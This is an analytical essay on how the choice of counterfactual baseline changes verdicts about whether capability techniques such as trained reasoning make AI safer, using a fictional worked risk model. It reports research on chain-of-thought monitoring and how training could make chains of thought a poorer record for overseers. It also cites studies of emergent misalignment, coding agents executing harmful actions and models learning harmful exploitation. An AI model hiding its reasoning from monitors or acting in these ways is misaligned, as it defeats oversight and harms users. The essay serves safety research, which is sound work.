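# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when judging the safety impact of a capability technique

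## Why judging a capability technique needs a comparison point

A capability technique is a method of training, running or combining AI models that raises what they can do, whatever its purpose. Examples include teaching a model to work through a problem in steps and connecting it to software that lets it browse the web and run code. Such a technique can also change how well developers can steer the resulting system and how much damage it could do. Researchers disagree about whether particular techniques have done more harm than good. Part of that disagreement is about the baseline, the situation without the technique that we compare against to measure its effect on safety. Two people who agree on every fact about a technique can still disagree about whether it made AI safer if they use different baselines.

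### Did reasoning make AI safer?

Earlier language models answered questions straight away. A reasoning system first generates a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in more or less ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without the technique answered "sugar cube" and justified it fluently. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle's lines and chose the bean. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, credited that year's gains in mathematics, coding and science to step-by-step reasoning more than to growth in model size.

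*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether models are safer when they reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to flag a request as harmful. The study ran four fairly small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with reasoning switched on and off, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. It drew 32 answers to each prompt in each setting, and four classifier models voted on which answers were refusals. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same majority outcome, refusal or compliance, in both settings. Where the outcome changed, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both, so no model improved on harmful and harmless requests together. A simple classifier could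 already predict the outcome quite well from a model's internal state at the first token of the chain of thought, which suggests that the prompt had largely determined the outcome before any reasoning appeared.

Other comparisons give different answers. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined requests whose harmful purpose a model must infer from a long text. With GPT-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, more reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses at every text length, though with diminishing gains. This experiment compares more reasoning with less on requests where the harm is hard to spot, so its result is compatible with that of Ri and colleagues.

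R1-70B is a clearer case. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made it by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on long chains of thought. The Instruct model was itself built from a raw base model that had not yet gone through safety training. *SafeChain* (2025) compared R1-70B with both kinds of ancestor. R1-70B looked safer than a raw Llama model, giving safe responses to 76.6% of the queries in that comparison, but less safe than the Instruct model. As *SafeChain* suggests, R1-70B probably inherited Meta's safety training and then lost some of it. If so, the comparison with the raw model wrongly attributes the effect of Meta's safety training to reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites further studies in which models trained on another model's chains of thought refused fewer harmful requests than the models they started from.

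Both halves of the *SafeChain* result concern the same model, and the verdict reversed because the comparison changed. We can't say whether reasoning made AI safer without specifying a baseline. None of these laboratory experiments bears on what developers would have built in 2025 if nobody had worked out how to train reasoning models, which may well be what someone asking the question wants to know.

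### The quantities in the comparison

Researchers often count compute, short for computational resources, in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a chip performs. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used each time someone runs it. Reasoning systems use more of both because they need extra training to produce useful chains of thought and extra inference to write them out. The on-off test of Ri and colleagues therefore holds training compute fixed while inference compute varies. Anyone who claims to compare two systems "at equal compute" has to specify which kind they mean.

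A capability measure is a score that represents what a system can do. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) builds a broader measure from twelve benchmarks. It puts the scores of many models in a table, rescales each benchmark to the same mean and spread, and extracts the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along that component. For the chat models in the sample, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results. The remaining variation can matter for a technique like reasoning, which helps much more with mathematics and code than with some other tasks, so how much more capable a reasoning model appears depends on the measure used.

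The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Alignment alone does not determine risk, because a well-aligned system may still be risky if its developer or user has bad intentions, and a badly aligned one may be too weak to do much damage.

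The safety impact of a technique is then a difference between two situations:

safety impact = risk with the technique − risk without it

A negative number means that the technique made things safer. This idea is close to what the same report calls marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. For a single release, the reference point is reasonably clear because the existing models are available to inspect. It is harder to set for a technique that dozens of developers might adopt, because the world without the technique would also have changed, and nobody can observe that world.

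### Two routes to risk

A technique affects risk by two routes. It makes systems more capable, and it changes how risky a system of given capability is. Write r(C) for the risk from a system of capability C that developers built by established methods. Suppose the technique raises capability from C₀ to C₁, and suppose it also multiplies the risk at any given level of capability by a factor m, the safety multiplier, where a value below 1 means safer. Then

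risk with the technique ÷ risk without it = m × r(C₁) ÷ r(C₀)

If the extra capability alone would double the risk, m must be below one half for total risk to fall. The formula is a simplification, because a technique's m may vary with the kind of harm or the level of capability. Also, r does not have to rise with C for every harm. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously.

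Reasoning affects safety by both routes. On the capability side, Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their strongest models of 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons. Reasoning was a large source of those capabilities, though not the only one.

The other route runs partly through oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when a model reasons in text, people or an automated monitor can read more of the computation behind its answer. Part of their argument concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results from later layers can re-enter earlier ones only through the text the model has written so far, so a long enough sequence of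 dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. On tasks hard enough to need such a sequence, some of the working must appear in the text, and a monitor may catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it.

That would push m down, but how far is uncertain. By this argument, some working must appear in the text, but the incriminating part need not. Korbak and colleagues also expect the advantage to be fragile, because training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good could make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer, and designs that reason in internal numerical states instead of text would lose the advantage altogether. The refusal results of Ri and colleagues suggest an m close to 1 for a different part of the risk, which depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests. One technique can easily have several multipliers, and an overall verdict has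 to weight them.

### Capabilities externalities and the safety-capabilities balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worried that work meant to improve safety often raises capability as well. They imagine a researcher who wants to improve model A on a safety metric. The researcher might produce model B, which improves the metric and leaves general capabilities unchanged, or model C, which improves both. They call model C's gain in general capabilities a capabilities externality. Since more intelligence can help or harm safety, they consider model C's overall effect less clear than model B's. One of their examples is training language models on user preferences, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that satisfies them better will tend to be more capable.

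Hendrycks and Mazeika's remedy is to judge research by the safety-capabilities balance, meaning whether it improves safety relative to general capabilities. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes measures that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model has already seen. Image models with better ImageNet accuracy also tend to be better at anomaly detection, so a researcher can appear to make safety progress just by improving general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika want methods that improve anomaly detection more than this trend predicts, so that safety research will "improve safety more than it would have been improved by default."

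Later evidence supports the demand for measurement. Ren and colleagues checked popular benchmarks two years later and found that scores on MT-Bench, which rates how good a chatbot's answers are, had a 78.7% correlation with their capability score and 79.8% with training compute. A developer could raise such a score by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on alignment.

The phrase "by default" is harder to define. Suppose a safety team's method adds six points to a safety metric and three points to a capability benchmark. The team added almost nothing to capabilities if a rival laboratory would have achieved the same three-point gain within the month, but a great deal if nobody would have achieved it for years. The two measurements, and their ratio of two to one, are the same in both cases. The safety gain has the same problem, since somebody else might have been about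 to achieve that too. A trend line across existing models does not solve this problem, because it shows which scores go together among models people have already built, not what they would have built next.

Hendrycks and Mazeika do consider what other people will do. They answer the objection that safety researchers need to advance capabilities to study some problems by saying that the rest of the field can be relied on to do that, since general capabilities are "obviously not neglected". This seems right, but if the field would have produced the extra capability anyway, then much of the externality in model C would have occurred regardless, and the case for preferring model B is weaker. How much weaker depends on how soon the field would have produced it, which their test does not take into account.

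Researchers who applied the framework had to fill the gap with their own judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to complete about their own papers. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) says in its sheet that it hastens capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. This answer uses other work of the same general kind as the baseline, and the sheet does not require the author to defend that choice.

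### Three baselines

A compute-matched comparison sets a system built with the technique beside one built without it, using the same amount of compute. It measures what a developer with a fixed compute budget gets, in capability and in risk, by adopting the technique. For reasoning, the second system might be a model that answers immediately but had a longer initial training run, so that both systems use the same total of training and inference compute. The two systems will usually differ in capability, so the comparison includes risk from that difference as well as risk from the technique's other effects.

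In a capability-matched comparison, the baseline is a system that performs equally well on a chosen measure without the technique. The comparison tests whether the technique is a safer way to get systems this capable, assuming they are going to exist anyway. For a reasoning model, the baseline would be a larger model that reaches the same score without writing out its steps. C₁ then equals C₀, so the capability terms in the formula cancel and only m remains.

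A trajectory-matched comparison compares the expected course of AI development with the technique to the expected course without it. Because it estimates the difference the technique makes to the world, it must account for the substitute, which is the method developers would have used if the technique had not been available, and for the dates at which systems of each capability would have arrived. For reasoning, that means estimating what the laboratories would have done in 2025 with the same chips and staff, and how many months would have passed before one of them tried training a model to think in steps.

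## One technique judged against three baselines: a worked calculation

A small model shows how much the three comparisons can differ. Its numbers are fictional round figures that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of how dangerous AI systems are.

### The ingredients

Suppose today's systems have a 2% chance per year of a serious failure (D = 2%), and this chance doubles with each tenfold increase in effective compute (b = 2). Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the quality of the methods. A developer who learns to get the same performance from a tenth of the compute has ten times as much effective compute as before.

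We need to express the technique's capability gain in the same units. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, do this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. They compare the scores of a model trained with compute C with and without the technique, then estimate C′, the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′ ÷ C. Our fictional technique has a gain of ten. We write the gain as 10^g, so g = 1 here, and a hundredfold gain would be g = 2.

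A tenfold gain is at least plausible for a major technique. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fits a curve through the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It uses the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Estimates across other models and two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about ten. With Anthropic's models, roughly half of the gain came from longer thinking each time the model ran, so a comparison that also held inference compute fixed would find a smaller gain.

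The last input is the safety multiplier, m = 0.7, which means that the technique cuts risk by 30% at any given level of capability. Some real techniques may well raise capability and lower m together, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests for chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a small model reasoning at length can match the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more inference compute. Neither paper gives a value for m.

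### Four verdicts on the same technique

The tenfold gain doubles the yearly risk from 2% to 4%, and the safety multiplier then reduces that risk by 30%. The yearly risk with the technique is therefore 0.7 × 4% = 2.8%.

The compute-matched alternative has a risk of 2.0%, so the technique raises risk by 0.8 percentage points and looks harmful. The capability-matched alternative, which a developer built with ten times the training compute, has a risk of 4.0%. Compared with that baseline, the technique lowers risk by 1.2 points and looks beneficial.

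Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how a better method shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left. Developers then need less compute for the same capability and can get more capability from the same compute. On the old curve, the compute-matched baseline is the point directly below the new system, and the capability-matched baseline is the point level with it. The difference in capability between these two points is the technique's capability gain, which corresponds to two percentage points of risk in this example.

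For the trajectory-matched comparison, suppose a substitute would have supplied 80% of the capability gain, so the replacement share s is 0.8. The model measures capability in tenfold steps of effective compute, so 80% of the gain multiplies compute by 10^0.8, or about 6.3, not by eight. If the substitute has no safety benefit, risk without the technique is 2% × 2^0.8, or about 3.48%. Against this baseline, the technique lowers risk by about 0.68 percentage points and looks beneficial.

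But if the substitute would have improved safety by the same amount, risk without the technique is 0.7 × 3.48%, or about 2.44%. The technique then adds about 0.36 percentage points of risk and looks harmful. Developers would have had the safety benefit anyway, so the technique contributes only the last fifth of the capability gain.

For trained reasoning, a substitute without the safety benefit might be a larger model that answers immediately. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps might share the benefit, and other substitutes fall in between. If the substitute replaces 80% of the gain, the technique starts to look harmful when the substitute's safety multiplier reaches about 0.80, which corresponds to only two thirds of the technique's safety benefit.

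### The break-even replacement share

For a substitute with no safety benefit, the general rule is

risk without the technique = D·b^(sg)

risk with the technique = m·D·b^g

The technique looks beneficial when the second quantity is smaller than the first. Setting them equal and dividing both sides by D·b^(sg) leaves m·b^(g(1 − s)) = 1. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives the break-even replacement share:

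s* = 1 − ln(1/m) ÷ (g·ln b)

With the numbers above, s* = 1 − 0.357 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.485. The technique lowers risk if developers would have obtained more than 48.5% of the capability gain by other means, and raises it if they would have obtained less.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures safety knowledge on a scale where each additional ln 2, about 0.693, halves every later risk. On that scale, our technique's capability gain adds 0.693 to risk, and its safety benefit subtracts 0.357. But a share s of the added risk would have arisen anyway, and the technique is responsible only for the rest. It breaks even when the rest equals 0.357.

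Risk without the technique is D when s = 0, which is the compute-matched baseline, and D·b^g when s = 1, which is the capability-matched baseline. So anyone who judges a technique's effect on the world by a compute-matched comparison is assuming that developers would have got none of the gain without it. Anyone who uses a capability-matched comparison for this is assuming that developers would have got all of the gain by other means that had no safety benefit. Either assumption may be close to the truth for some techniques, but it needs an argument.

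D no longer appears in the formula for s*. If two people's estimates of the danger of today's systems differ by a factor of a hundred, they will disagree about how much the technique matters, but that difference gives them no reason to disagree about whether it helps or harms.

### When the choice of baseline does not matter

As s rises from 0 to 1, risk without the technique rises from 2% to 4%. For every value of s, the technique is beneficial if m is below 0.5, because risk with it is then below 2%, and harmful if m is above 1, because risk with it is then above 4%. The choice of baseline can change the verdict only when m is between 0.5 and 1. In the table, m varies while D, b and g stay as before, and each column heading gives the risk without the technique.

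| m | Risk with the technique | Compute-matched (2.00%) | Trajectory-matched, s = 0.8, substitute no safer (3.48%) | Trajectory-matched, s = 0.8, substitute equally safe (m × 3.48%) | Capability-matched (4.00%) | Break-even s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6% | beneficial | beneficial | harmful | beneficial | none |
| 0.6 | 2.4% | harmful | beneficial | harmful | beneficial | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | harmful | beneficial | harmful | beneficial | 0.49 |
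| 0.9 | 3.6% | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial | 0.85 |
| 1.1 | 4.4% | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | none |

The rule about m below 0.5 doesn't apply to the column for an equally safe substitute. There m multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the technique looks harmful for every s below 1, however safe it is. A safety benefit doesn't count in a technique's favour if the world would have had it anyway.

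The limits also depend on the size of the capability gain. The lower limit, b^(−g), falls to 0.25 for a hundredfold gain, so the baseline matters for a wider range of techniques when the gain is large. With m = 0.7, the technique is judged harmful against the compute-matched baseline only if the compute-equivalent gain exceeds about 3.3. The range of 1 to 100 that Epoch AI found for reasoning includes values above and below this threshold.

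A technique's gain may also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the training compute at which researchers measure it, because some improvements are worth more in large training runs than in small ones. A value of g from a small experiment could therefore put a technique on the wrong side of the threshold at the scale where developers use it.

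### Does risk really double?

The formula has a conventional form. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of catastrophe, makes the rate of catastrophe proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology and x falls as society gives up more consumption for safety. Doubling with each tenfold rise in A corresponds to α of about 0.30, and x^β plays the same role as m. A yearly probability can't follow this formula indefinitely, because six more tenfold rises would take 2% past 100%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this by using a rate, from which they calculate the probability of survival.

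Whether b should be 2, or even above 1, is a harder question. An earlier model of competition between developers, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), has a parameter for how much spending on performance reduces safety, and this parameter can be positive or negative. The paper gives self-driving cars as a case where the conflict might disappear, since few people would buy a fast car that crashes.

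Tests of current models give mixed evidence on whether more capable models do more harm. *SABER* (2026) examines coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a software project. On the paper's measure of harmful execution, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.6%, against 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. One likely reason is that the newer model got stuck less often and so had more chances to do damage. In the Qwen3.5 family, however, the rate fell slightly with size, from 78.6% for the model with 9 billion parameters to 73.4% for the one with 397 billion.

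*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, finds that models that follow instructions better also tend to be safer. Its safety rate excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so a weak model doesn't score as safe just because it was unable to cause harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds only a weak relation between general capability and how readily models choose unsafe actions. On these measures, b could be a little above 1, about 1 or below 1.

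None of them measures the yearly chance of a serious failure, which also depends on how much damage a system can do. The baselines disagree only if b is large enough. With m = 0.7 and g = 1, the technique is beneficial on all three baselines if b is below about 1.43 and the substitute has no safety benefit.

Risk could also follow a different curve between the two endpoints. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a danger proportional to the logarithm of consumption, and one that levels off at a maximum. Suppose each tenfold rise in effective compute in our model adds two percentage points to the risk instead of doubling it. The endpoints are still 2% and 4%, so the compute-matched and capability-matched results don't change. The trajectory-matched baseline at s = 0.8 becomes 3.6%, and the break-even share falls from 0.485 to 0.4.

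A sudden jump in risk would distort the calculation more. Researchers have seen something like this in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found almost no effect in the smallest of 13 models and the largest effect in one with 671 billion parameters, though the trend was uneven and one mid-sized model improved. Suppose that risk stays at 2% until effective compute has grown ninefold, then jumps to 4%. The substitute reaches only 6.3 times today's effective compute, so risk stays at 2%, while the technique passes the ninefold threshold and raises risk to 4%. The technique then looks harmful at s = 0.8, even though the substitute would have supplied most of the capability.

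### What else the model leaves out

The model covers a single year, so it leaves out when capabilities arrive and how long the dangerous period lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster development can reduce total risk over time even when it raises risk now. A yearly figure also excludes what Gan calls step risk, the danger of training a stronger system, which does not depend on how long people use it.

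The example also has only one developer. Suppose the technique makes a capable system cheap enough for a second developer to build one, and the two systems fail independently. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.972², or about 5.5%. This is higher than the 4% for one equally capable system built without the technique, so even the capability-matched verdict would change if we counted all the systems in the world. A second developer is a realistic possibility when a technique is cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for the techniques they surveyed typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, and they expected a wider range of people to be able to improve leading models.

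Competition also changes how fast developers go. In an illustrative scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from automated coding to systems that surpass human scientists, and a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each competing firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner in expectation, but can raise or lower the risk. If a technique works like extra resources, its effect may depend on the state of the race as well as on m and g.

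Even a single developer might respond to a safer technique by taking more risk. With m = 0.7, a developer prepared to accept a 4% risk could raise effective compute by a further factor of about 3.3 before reaching that level. *Notes on risk compensation* models a laboratory that weighs the benefits of capability against the chance of catastrophe. In the simplest version, a laboratory that regards life without AI as exactly as bad as catastrophe offsets the whole safety gain. If it prefers life without AI to catastrophe, as most people presumably would, safety work can leave the world less safe, because it makes deploying a dangerous system worthwhile. The strength of this result depends on the assumption that the benefits of capability have no ceiling. If they have one, the offset can be much smaller.

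Finally, nobody would know m precisely enough to put it at 0.7. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning. In one environment, two models without safety training learned harmful exploitation that some chat models of the same size largely avoided. But safety training could reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on the environment's design. An estimate of m from one setting may therefore have the wrong sign in another.

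Uncertainty about m does not change the expected risk if the average value of m stays the same, because risk is proportional to m. If m is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.0, expected risk with the technique is still 2.8%. But compared with the 3.48% baseline, the technique is equally likely to remove 1.88 percentage points of risk or add 0.52. Uncertainty about g raises the expected risk, because each further tenfold gain doubles a larger number. If the compute-equivalent gain is equally likely to be 1 or 100, expected risk with the technique rises to 3.5%, although the average value of g is still 1.

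## Comparison at equal compute

In a compute-matched comparison, a developer either adopts the technique or spends the same amount of compute on its existing methods. Any added capability counts as an effect of the technique, which is why the worked calculation shows the fictional technique raising risk from 2.0% to 2.8%. The comparison therefore estimates the full effect of adoption on a developer whose compute budget would have stayed the same and who had no other improvement planned.

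The control is the system built without the technique. Most techniques need some compute, and the control has to use that compute for something else. Epoch AI considers this comparison for o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. In its strongest setting, o1 scored 77% on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training. Epoch AI judges that if OpenAI had used that compute to continue the initial training, the score would barely have changed. At equal training compute, then, the technique caused almost all of the improvement. But o1 also uses far more compute for each answer, and matching training compute doesn't give the control any of that extra compute.

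### Equal in what?

The simplest quantity to hold fixed is training compute, counted in floating-point operations, but this is ambiguous when one model helps to train another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with only 3% of BERT's training compute. A control trained from scratch on that 3% would be much weaker, and Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly thirty to forty. But the student could not exist without the teacher, and including BERT's own training brings the total to 103%. A control with that budget is BERT itself, or something slightly better. Against that control, distillation makes the system a little weaker.

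If risk follows the curve in the worked calculation, and distillation doesn't affect safety at a given capability, then distillation multiplies risk by about 2.8 under the first way of counting and reduces it slightly under the second. Which is right depends on whose compute budget we mean. A developer that trained the teacher for other reasons can leave out the compute used to train it, but one that starts from nothing has to include it. A developer that distils a rival's model benefits from compute that someone else supplied.

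Synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model, raises the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating it accounted for about 25% of the compute budget for the initial training of phi-4, a small language model. That figure excludes the training of GPT-4o, which generated the data. The EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Two regulators could therefore have disagreed about which control had equal compute for the same training run.

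A second option is to count training and inference compute together over the model's whole life. This matters most for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, meaning they are rewarded for reaching correct answers. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to training compute. But in one example, the resulting chains of thought were about thirty times as long as before, so each answer took about thirty times as much compute to produce.

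In the charts OpenAI published for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take a ten-thousandfold increase. The later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over an increase of that size. As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

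By this estimate, initial training improves a model more than inference or reinforcement learning does for the same proportional increase in compute. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model used about 100 times as much initial training compute as the one before. The same improvement would take roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. These estimates date from October 2025 and rest on a few benchmarks and on charts with no numbers on their compute axes, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

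Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first, because developers had used so little of it. If the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the initial training, the total rose by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as initial training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. A compute-matched comparison of reinforcement learning would therefore have needed little extra compute in the control for o1, but would need much more for later models.

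### How use of the model can reverse the verdict

Suppose the fictional technique uses compute in the same proportions as an early reasoning model. Without the technique, initial training takes one unit of compute, and answering questions briefly over the model's life takes another. With it, training takes 1.01 units and answering takes 30, for a total of about 31. The control also gets 31 units. Assume it answers the same number of questions, still briefly, and its developer follows the usual advice to enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. The control's size, and so the compute it uses per answer, then grows with the square root of its training compute. Its 31 units therefore divide into about 26 for training and 5 for inference.

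That control is more capable than the system with the technique, whose compute-equivalent gain is ten. The control's yearly risk is about 5.3%, compared with 2.8% for the system with the technique, so the technique looks beneficial.

Now suppose people hardly use the model, so brief answers take only 0.01 units over its life. The control gets about 1.3 units of training and has a risk of about 2.2%, so the technique looks harmful again, even though only the amount of use has changed. A real developer may not have 31 units, and might serve fewer customers instead, which would change the risk in a way this calculation leaves out.

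### Money and time

A developer's budget is in money, which also buys things that a count of operations leaves out. Davidson and colleagues describe a method for improving mathematical answers in which people mark each step of a model's working as right or wrong. The extra training took about 0.001% of the original training compute, but labelling the 800,000 steps, even at five seconds each, would take more than a thousand hours of work. A comparison at equal compute treats this labour as free, so a comparison at equal cost would have to give the control's developer the labellers' wages to spend on something else.

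The price of compute also falls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat the performance a developer can buy as depending on hardware prices, which determine how many operations the money buys, and algorithms, which determine how much performance those operations produce. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, through both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Comparing two systems built for the same money in different years would count the gains from cheaper chips as part of the technique's effect.

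Comparing at equal elapsed time gives yet another answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of a transformer's central operations, saves time and energy without changing the number of floating-point operations. Its capability gain at equal operations is therefore zero. But if a technique like this let a developer do twice as many operations with the same chips in the same weeks, risk on the fictional curve would rise from 2% to about 2.5%.

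It is probably best to hold equal whichever resource limits the developer. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and a launch date, that is chip time. For a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, it may well be inference compute. If a study reports only "equal compute" without saying which kind, readers will often assume it means training compute.

### Converting compute into capability

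Researchers can convert between compute and capability using the compute-equivalent gain from the worked calculation. Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain for a range of techniques from published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases, mostly among GPT-3-generation models, in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it.

Chain-of-thought prompting illustrates the method. Google trained its 62- and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On two sets of mathematics problems, adding worked examples of reasoning to the prompt improved the smaller model more than switching to the larger one did. The larger model had used about nine times as much training compute, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

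Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20, but the gains varied widely between tests. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 when measured by human judges' preferences, which it was trained to optimise, but none on many standard language tests.

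Davidson and colleagues also point out a bias in their estimates. PaLM's largest model had trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained one would have improved more on the 62-billion-parameter model, which would have made the estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting smaller. When they repeated the estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller. A very large gain can also mean that scaling improves performance on the task very little. For one technique, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which they considered implausible. For some tasks the gain is undefined, because no amount of training lets a language model browse the web without tools.

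*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead defines the gain as how much less compute a model with the technique needs to match one without it. The two definitions agree only if the technique reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

### How fast methods improve anyway

The control's developer carries on "as before", but that doesn't specify which training methods the developer uses. Training methods improve all the time, so a control built with last year's methods differs from the new system in much more than one technique. How much this matters depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that vary widely.

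*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. It uses three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, to measure how much capability rises with compute alone. It attributes any further rise among leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The range runs from no fall to fiftyfold, largely because the slope of capability against compute differs between the three families. The newest, Llama 3.1, implies about twentyfold by itself, and the older two imply four- or fivefold.

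The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a faster estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took a series of capability levels and, for each, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and sixtyfold on a weighted average. These rates probably overstate progress in general, because later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length, which moves compute from training to inference, where this method doesn't count it. MIRI expected a fall of about twentyfold over the following year.

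*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three low estimates, all about three- to fourfold a year, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI reviewed most of this literature and settled on tenfold a year, though the writer says that figure might change from day to day.

The table shows what each rate would do to the fictional 2% risk over a year in which nothing but methods improved.

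| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Risk after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 3.4% (2.0–6.5%) |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 4.0% (2.5–6.5%) |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 4.9% (2.5–9.9%) |

At equal compute, the technique adds only 0.8 percentage points. If the control is a year old, the uncertainty about everything else that improved in that year is several times larger than this effect. The problem affects any comparison between a new model and an older one of similar training compute, and researchers can avoid it by building both systems at the same time.

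*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* questions whether algorithmic progress has a single yearly rate. It compares small transformers with small LSTMs, the design that preceded them. In its experiments, the transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. By extrapolation, the advantage would have been about 77 times at the scale of large training runs in 2017 and several hundred times by 2023. Most of the other improvements tested saved less than a factor of two, and their benefit didn't grow with scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress comes from a few old discoveries that become more valuable as training runs grow. The extrapolation is long, since the experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the largest runs.

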